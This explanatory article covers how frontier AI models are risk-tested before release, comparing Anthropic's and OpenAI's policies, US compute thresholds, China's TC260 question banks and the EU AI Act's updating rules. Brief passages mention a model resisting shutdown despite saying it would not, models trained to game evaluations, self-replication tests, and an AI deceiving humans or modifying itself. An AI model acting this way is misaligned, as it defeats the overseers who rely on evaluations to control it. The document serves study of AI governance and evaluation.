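# Standardised risk evaluation of generative AI models before release, and how its standards are kept up to date

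## What a pre-release risk evaluation is, and why its standards go out of date

A pre-release risk evaluation is a set of tests run on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer offers it to customers. Testers look for abilities or behaviour that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They concentrate on the most capable generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text, code or images. A company trains such a model once, and millions of people then use it for purposes nobody listed beforehand.

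Developers began this testing voluntarily, and every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The European Union has made evaluation a legal duty for the most capable models. There is still no settled method. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A standard here is a written set of rules that a regulator can use to compare different models' results and can enforce on developers.

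### One model, from training to release

The US developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The *System Card* (2026), the test report that came with it, shows how an evaluation runs in practice.

Evaluators can only test a model for a danger that has been defined precisely. Anthropic has defined two in chemistry and biology. A model meets the definition of CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon. It meets the definition of CB-2, the more serious danger, if it replaces the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

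Testers use tasks that stand in for parts of building a weapon, because they can't let a volunteer build one to see whether the model helps. For CB-1, Anthropic used virology questions with images, two long planning tasks about acquiring a pathogen, and a task about getting DNA orders past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Experts also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help.

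Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It matters because a model that refuses a dangerous question looks harmless even if it could have answered. Anthropic therefore ran much of the biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, and also generally gave the human participants web search and research tools. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

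The testers then compare the results with a threshold, the value at which a duty or a precaution begins. On the planning tasks, Anthropic had set the threshold at 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology questions, the threshold was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. The model fell short on the DNA task, where even the lower of the two concern levels required success with all ten pathogens and it succeeded with one. Anthropic puts little trust in the DNA test, because its automatic scoring can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might, and plans to retire it.

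The expert ratings were less clear-cut than the scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave a median rating of 2, meaning the model could save an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model, and often with which safeguards and to which customers. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities, while admitting that it could not be fully confident, and concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. It then released the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version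 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A company can act on an evaluation without proof that a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections because rising test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give novices dangerous help. When evaluations are used this way, a company needs evidence that a model is safe before releasing it without the stronger protections.

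MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, says the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises in which people found the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. If that is right, automated tests had the least influence on the hardest question in the evaluation, even though they are the easiest part to write into a standard.

### What the main kinds of test measure

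A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures how well the model, working alone, does on those tasks under stated conditions. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, which makes them a natural basis for a standard, but their scores are less reliable than they look. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a European body to maintain evaluation standards, collects evidence that changing the phrasing or layout of questions can shift results substantially. Even with identical wording, one science benchmark gave noisy results across ten runs.

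In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make the model do something harmful. Expert red-teaming uses specialists, such as the biologists in the Mythos 5.1 case. It measures what a determined and skilled user can get out of the model, and the team can change its approach as it learns. But the result depends heavily on who is on the team, how long they have and what access they get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Red-teaming is also hard to standardise. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded it from the scope of its best-practice document, along with tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

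An uplift study asks how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three groups as a minimum: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their measure is a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

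If novices complete two steps of a stand-in task unaided and six with the model, U is 3. If they complete none unaided and some with the model, U is infinite, which the researchers flag for the closest scrutiny.

This ratio comes closest to measuring what regulators worry about, but a rise from 1 per cent success to 5 per cent gives the same U as a rise from 20 per cent to 100. Those are very different dangers, so a standard would need the underlying rates too. Uplift studies are also slow. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large one can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week.

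### What a standard can fix

A standard can specify which models someone must test, how to test them, what result counts as too risky, and who checks the work. A regime can have strict rules for one of these and no rules for another.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common indicator for choosing which models to evaluate. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since nobody can measure capabilities before a model exists, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold.

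Rules on method cover matters such as prompt wording, the number of runs, the tools the model may use, and whether testers examine it with or without its safeguards.

Developers agree in principle on what counts as too risky but differ in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists five large developers whose published policies all tie release to risk thresholds. The developers define and test those thresholds so differently that their results are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such policies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

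The AI Act provides for three kinds of tester, according to Paskov and colleagues: the developer, the Commission's AI Office, and independent experts acting for that office. Outside the Act, checking depends on private agreements. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. To its credit, METR discloses this, but an evaluator in that position works with the access and information the developer chooses to give.

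### "High-risk" and "systemic risk"

In everyday English, a high-risk generative model is one whose abilities or reach could cause severe harm. The EU AI Act gives "high-risk" a different meaning.

The Act's high-risk category covers AI *systems*, meaning finished products with an interface, and depends on their purpose. According to the European Commission, the law lists specific uses in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and also covers AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even though it could never help anyone make a weapon.

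A different test applies to the models from which companies build such products. Under the EU AI Act, the test is whether a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk", a risk that stems from high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, with effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Safeguards generally do not take a model out of this class, because in the European Commission's view they reduce the risk but the model still presents it. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it for systemic risk, and a firm that builds a recruitment tool on it has to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

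The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs, and notes that the term has a different meaning in the Act.

### How a standard ages

Suppose a country requires every developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute to ask the model 200 questions about growing viruses. If the model scores above 60 per cent, the developer must add extra safeguards before releasing it. Three virologists check the developer's work.

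In the first year, the best models score between 30 and 55 per cent, and the rule works well enough. Two years later, every new model scores above 95. The test is now saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that the regulator cannot use it to tell which of them is more dangerous. Every new model also exceeds the threshold. A threshold can stop being useful even before its test saturates. On the virology questions in Anthropic's evaluation, the three most recent models scored 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58. These scores are well below the maximum, but they are all so far above the expert average of 0.221 that using it as a threshold does not distinguish between the models.

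Suppose someone posts the 200 questions and their answers online, and they end up in the training data for a developer's next model. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how developers and others evaluate AI models, compares it to seeing the exam paper before the exam. The model's score rises without any improvement in its skill with viruses. The regulator then overestimates the danger, which is at least a cautious mistake. If the leaked questions came from a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the regulator would be falsely reassured.

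An evaluation result can also go out of date when the model itself has not changed. For example, a developer might test a model with plain prompts, record a score of 50 per cent and release it. Six months later, an outsider connects the same model to a search engine for scientific papers and lets it check its own drafts, and it scores 70 per cent. The recorded result is now out of date, even though the developer broke no rule. Paskov and colleagues cite several studies in which prompting, additional training or surrounding software meaningfully altered results. Developers can also now improve performance by using more computation when the model answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this may undermine thresholds that count only the computation used in training. A model just below such a threshold can then do things that were expected only of models above it.

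Last, models become good at finding flaws in banking software, a new danger that no question about viruses will reveal. The three virologists are unlikely to notice it either, so both the test and the choice of checkers are out of date. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes the general point that evaluators who search only within a predefined set of harms will miss any harm outside it, however thoroughly they search. In one current open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), for example, Gaikwad found that non-English prompts led to harms that English benchmarks miss. More tests of the same kind would not have found these harms, which is why Gaikwad argues for evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

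### Why not simply keep changing it?

If the regulator replaced the 200 questions every few months, the test would keep up with the risk, which would reduce most of these problems. But nobody could compare a model tested in March with one tested in September. Developers would also lose legal certainty, because a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would not know which test the finished model had to pass.

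The European Commission faced this trade-off when deciding what counts as a new model. For now, it treats every version that a developer derives from the same large initial training run as one model, citing legal certainty. It concedes that a good boundary is hard to define. The drawback is that a release that a company markets as new may legally be an old model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission accepts that a later release may still benefit from that delay.

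Paskov and colleagues argue for standards that can change, because overly rigid ones could hold back a young field, and having a standard may even do harm if nobody adapts it. But major legislation typically takes years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

To speed up the slowest tests, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using studies of older models to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Evaluators would run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would save months, but the forecasts would share the weaknesses of benchmarks, because once scores reach their ceiling, the forecast stops rising even if the danger continues to grow.

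Another approach is to put the duty to evaluate in a law that is hard to change and set the numbers and tests through quicker procedures. The European Commission describes the AI Act as flexible and future-proof partly because the Commission can adjust the compute threshold without new legislation. Carey (2025) is more critical of this flexibility in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a category whose content can shift. Both descriptions can be true. The threshold tracks the risk only if someone updates it, and developers can work with the changes if they know who may make them, on what evidence and with how much notice.

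## The first pre-release tests: company pledges, compute thresholds and China's question banks, from 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, tested whether the model could spread on its own, for example by earning money and renting computers to run copies of itself. The group ran the same evaluation on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and its outside testers also tested GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. No law required these tests.

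### The case for testing, 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described these early tests and argued that all frontier developers should run more of them. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most tests at the time looked for other problems, such as bias, toxic language and false statements.

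They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. They expected alignment to be harder to test, because a model can state that it doesn't object to being shut down and still resist when it gets a real opportunity. Their rule of thumb was therefore that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm once somebody misused it or the model itself went wrong.

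The EU AI Act, then a draft, focused on risky uses, such as the applications it listed as "high-risk". Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a field that looked harmless, so testing had to cover the model as well as its use.

They wanted developers to test smaller models for warning signs before a big training run, then test at intervals during training. After release, developers would test again before launching any update that could raise the risk, including new tools. A large update would go through the whole process, and developers could judge its size by the extra training or the gain in benchmark scores. The researchers also suggested that regulators might set a minimum time for testing before release.

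They acknowledged that such tests could fail. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, so a test in its first weeks would have underrated it. Developers might also train a model to pass, either accidentally, if the questions leaked, or deliberately, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. As a remedy, the researchers proposed that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

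Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out what governments could do. They wanted a process for writing safety standards, a duty for developers to report what they were doing to regulators, and some means of enforcement. They expected self-regulation to help at first but not to be enough. The strongest tool they considered was requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

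They also worried that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that early rules could lock in immature methods. They therefore asked for standards that experts could revise quickly. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too vague for a law, and suggested starting with models trained with very large amounts of compute. Regulators would refine this criterion later, since better data and algorithms can produce a state-of-the-art model with less compute.

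### Anthropic's retesting rule

The standards began as company policies. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to add significant danger. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

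Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It had to detect this in time, so its policy needed a rule for when to test again. The original rule required new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after three months of improvements to an already trained model.

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a method that makes each operation twice as effective, effective compute has risen fourfold, and tests are due. The time limit covered improvements such as better prompting and new tools.

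The policy also called for a buffer. A model that passed its tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Tests were to be repeated at every fourfold increase, so the next round would take place before a model reached that level.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and found that its latest tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. The doubt about the buffer matters much more than the three-day delay, because the fourfold interval between tests was safe only if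 the buffer existed.

The October 2024 version extended the time limit to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter limit had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing. The 2024 version also dropped tests specified in advance and instead required Anthropic to make a case, using the best evidence at the time, that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

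Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The compute trigger is gone.

| Version | When Anthropic must assess risk | What it must show | If safeguards fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of later improvements | No warning signs in specified tests, with a sixfold buffer | Pause training or delay release |
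| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise, or six months of later improvements | A case that the model is far enough from the thresholds | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | Its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

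Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. The company does not publish one with each release, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Under the old rule, an outsider who knew the compute figures could have worked out when a test was due, whereas the new triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what is "significantly" more capable or risky.

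Anthropic also changed its promise to pause. It now argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. It commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own protections are worse. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

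Anthropic's 2026 policy reverses a position the company took in 2023. A footnote in the original policy said that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because the company wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The 2026 policy lets Anthropic justify a release partly by comparing its models' risks with those that other developers already impose. Anthropic must explain the comparison publicly, and if it plays a major role in the justification, the board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

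GovAI thinks honesty about such constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Outside review is mandatory only in some cases, mainly when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

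The weaker promise removes some of the pressure that such policies were meant to create. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea, says that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they could not train the next model without them. Anthropic now tries to keep up that pressure by publishing a list of safety goals and grading its own progress against them, but missing a goal does not oblige it to stop anything.

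### OpenAI's automated tests

OpenAI found that testing could not keep pace with its releases. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement, says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore built a growing set of automated tests that could keep up, and kept slower "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

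That division of labour makes sense if the deep dives happen often enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, notes that OpenAI plans to run them less often than the automated tests. If an automated test stops reflecting the real danger just after a deep dive, several models could pass it before an expert notices the problem.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI was automating its tests to run them more often or to spend less time on each model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness at OpenAI, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". The minimum testing period that Shevlane and colleagues had suggested would have settled part of this argument, but OpenAI's framework was voluntary,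 as were safety evaluations in the US and the UK at that time.

OpenAI's rules also say it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

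OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company was still classifying models under it in July 2026, when it released three at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High" in the first two areas and below "High" in self-improvement. Classifying three models in three areas requires nine separate judgements, which helps explain why the company wanted tests it could run automatically.

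### The American compute limits

The reporting duties that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed became part of US policy within four months. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require information from AI developers. Companies had to tell the federal government if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also had to report their red-team test results and how they protected the model from theft. The order set no pass mark and did not require a licence.

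That limit was ten times the EU's later figure of 10<sup>25</sup>, and probably no model then on the market reached it. It targeted the next generation of models, which Anderljung and colleagues had advised regulators to treat as potentially dangerous.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, meaning the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins, the limit was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower. A general limit on compute is based on the assumption that a model trained on many subjects becomes dangerous only when it is very large. A model trained only on biology could become good at designing a harmful protein while using far too little compute to reach the general limit.

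Anderljung and colleagues had excluded such narrow models from their definition of frontier AI for a related reason. It is easy to foresee the harm from a model built to predict how toxic a compound is or how virulent a germ is, so they thought more targeted rules would suit such models better. In one experiment they cited, researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

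The biological limit was a targeted rule of this kind, and such rules only help with dangers that somebody has already thought of. It applied only to models trained on biological sequences, so it would not have covered the drug-discovery system, which worked with chemical compounds, whatever its size.

Both numbers in the order were temporary, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them with technical conditions and update those regularly. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty was as easy to change as the numbers, because a new president can cancel an executive order with a signature. The White House returned to the subject of frontier model testing in 2026 with Executive Order 14409.

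### China's question banks

China's rules apply to generative AI services for the public and use no compute threshold. Government measures from 2023 require some providers to carry out a security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explained how to do one in technical document TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment. Providers submit the assessment report when they file their service with the authorities.

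TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps almost the same list. In both, the test begins with a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out forbidden content, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
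|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, separatism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

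The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. The national standard also requires the bank to cover every language and type of content the service offers, including images, audio and video.

The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. People read the answers, and at least 90 per cent must contain none of the 31 risks. The 2024 document sets the same 90 per cent minimum for two further samples, one checked by keywords and the other by a classification model, a program that sorts text into categories. The national standard combines the keyword and model checks into a single automated check.

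A model that refused every question would do very well on this test. The provider therefore builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The provider samples at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which allows 15 mistakes in a sample of 300. The second bank is a sensible addition because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every question on a sensitive subject.

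A provider also may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then inspect at least 4,000 items from the training data, and 96 per cent of them must pass. Software inspects at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must pass.

Under the 2024 document, the provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, the legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. The possible findings are that the service fully meets the requirements, partially meets them or meets none. A provider that falls short on one point can explain what it has done and how it plans to comply.

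Both texts call for new questions at least once a month and weekly updates to a separate library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. They also require a provider to reassess its service after an "important" update to the model, but neither text defines "important" in its list of terms.

The monthly refresh is recommended rather than required. Under the 2024 document, providers "shall" update the questions in a timely manner but only "should" do so monthly, and failing a "should" provision does not affect the overall conclusion. The minimum sizes of the banks are also "should" provisions. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full national standard, puts the 90 per cent pass mark among its main requirements but moves the size of the banks, the sampling, the monthly refresh and the pass marks for refusals to an appendix labelled "for reference".

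The national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but providers have a reason to follow it because, according to its introduction, it supports the filing process. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and state bodies.

It is hard to tell how well providers comply. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts whether Chinese companies will follow such standards in the rush to release new models. It also says that the standards body has often delayed publication. For example, the authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025 but did not put it online until the end of June.

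### What a 90 per cent pass mark allows

A 90 per cent pass mark on 1,000 questions permits 100 bad answers. The result also depends on which questions happen to be in the sample. For a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 90 per cent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or a little under one percentage point. In 95 out of 100 samples, the score would fall within about two points of the true rate, between 88 and 92 per cent. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent would pass a single sample about one time in six, although it has to pass the automated checks too.

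This kind of testing may be good enough for forbidden content. No single insult or forbidden slogan does enormous damage, so an authority that wants less of such material can reasonably set a maximum rate. Testers have many examples to use, and a trained reader can usually recognise a violation. Monthly updates also suit the subject, because new events and slang change what people ask and what censors want to suppress.

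The pass mark is an average, however, so a model can pass while failing every question on one subject. Suppose a provider's bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model that failed all 25 but passed every other question would score 97.5 per cent. The model could also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank are on the subject, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and the model is allowed 15 mistakes.

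Providers also write their own questions. A company that scores 95 per cent may have an easier bank than one that scores 91, so the common pass mark does not make their results comparable. The national standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a good way to fix known faults, but if the provider uses the same bank for the official assessment, the score will partly measure how well the model has learned those questions. Shevlane and colleagues recommended private tests to address this problem.

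Rare and severe harm needs a different kind of test. If a model gives seriously dangerous help once in every 10,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 would contain no such answer about nine times in ten, yet a million similar requests would produce about 100 of them. Asking more questions would help a little, but checking whether an answer contains forbidden content does not show how much closer it would bring someone to a working weapon. Measuring that requires the expert tests and uplift studies that developers use for biology.

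In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and that people might use it to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no questions or pass marks to that advice, and the main requirements of the 2025 standard omit it. A provider can therefore reach every pass mark without measuring how much its model would help someone make a weapon.

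## How the EU AI Act lets its own rules be updated, 2024 to 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. An explanatory note in the Act adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release. The Act does not name a specific test or set a pass mark like China's 90 per cent.

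Article 55 therefore requires developers to keep their evaluation protocols stable but also to update them. A protocol becomes standardised when many developers run it in the same way long enough for a regulator to compare their results. But to stay at the state of the art, they have to drop it once researchers find a better one.

Lawmakers wrote the duty into the Act and let the Commission and others change much of the detail through quicker procedures, which have now existed for more than two years.

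### Which models a provider must evaluate

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools that include indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. That presumption was still in force on 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

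The explanatory note in Holistic AI's *Recital 111* describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. The figure covers all the compute used to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows how much it plans to use, so it can tell before training ends whether the model will exceed the threshold. Once it knows, Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission.

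A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no such risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model.

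To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and related abilities such as autonomy, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. Only reach has a cut-off: the Commission presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex sets no minimum benchmark score and doesn't say how to weight the criteria, so the developer of a model below 10<sup>25</sup> would find it hard to predict a designation. A developer whose model is designated can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

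### What can change without a new law

The European Commission updates the Act's rules mainly through delegated acts and implementing acts. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law, and can be blocked by the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments. An implementing act sets uniform rules for applying a law, usually after a committee of national officials has voted on it.

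| Provision | What can change | Who acts, and on what grounds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, plus extra benchmarks and indicators | Commission, by delegated act, when needed to reflect the state of the art | No deadline |
| Article 52(4) | The Annex XIII criteria for designating models | Commission, by delegated act | No deadline |
| Article 7 | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III | Commission, by delegated act, after comparing risks | Yearly check of whether the list needs changing |
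| Article 56 | Codes of practice | AI Office encourages revisions, and the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate | Regular monitoring, with no set interval |
| Article 40 | Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A deadline in each request |
| Article 41 | Common specifications, a substitute for missing standards | Commission, by implementing act, if the standards bodies fail | No deadline |
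| Articles 68 and 90 | Whether a particular model needs scrutiny | Scientific panel sends an alert, and the Commission decides what to do | At any time |
| Article 112 | The Act itself | Commission reports and proposes, and Parliament and Council legislate | Yearly for some lists, with wider reports from 2028 |

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts on the thresholds "when necessary". This is a duty, but the Commission largely decides when it applies. The article's two examples of progress, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, may also require opposite changes to the threshold. If better algorithms let a company use 10<sup>24</sup> operations to build a model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup>, the Commission would need to lower the threshold tenfold to keep covering models with that level of ability. But if cheaper chips let 30 companies pass 10<sup>25</sup>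 while the leaders use a hundred times more, covering only the leaders would require a higher threshold.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models on the market, which is a reason to raise the threshold for mandatory evaluation as those models improve. But a model that could help a novice grow a virus in 2024 can still do so in 2027, when it is far from the most advanced. If the threshold kept rising, such a model would no longer have to be evaluated, even if no one had shown that it was safe.

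Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the Annex XIII criteria. For example, it could turn the general reference to benchmarks into a named test with a minimum score. In 2025, researchers proposed something similar for Article 51, a capability score that would be revised every six months.

Article 7 covers high-risk uses rather than models, but it has the most carefully written conditions for change. According to Holistic AI's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within an area already in Annex III, such as employment or law enforcement, and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission weighs eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, whether people can reverse its results and what benefits it brings.

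To remove a use from the list, the Commission must show that it no longer poses any significant risk and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Adding a use is easier, because it needs only to be as risky as something already on the list. The Commission can't delete an entry merely because its risk has fallen below that of the others. The stricter test for removal makes sense for a safety law, since a wrong deletion may expose people to harm while a wrong addition mainly costs companies money, but it also means that the list will tend to grow.

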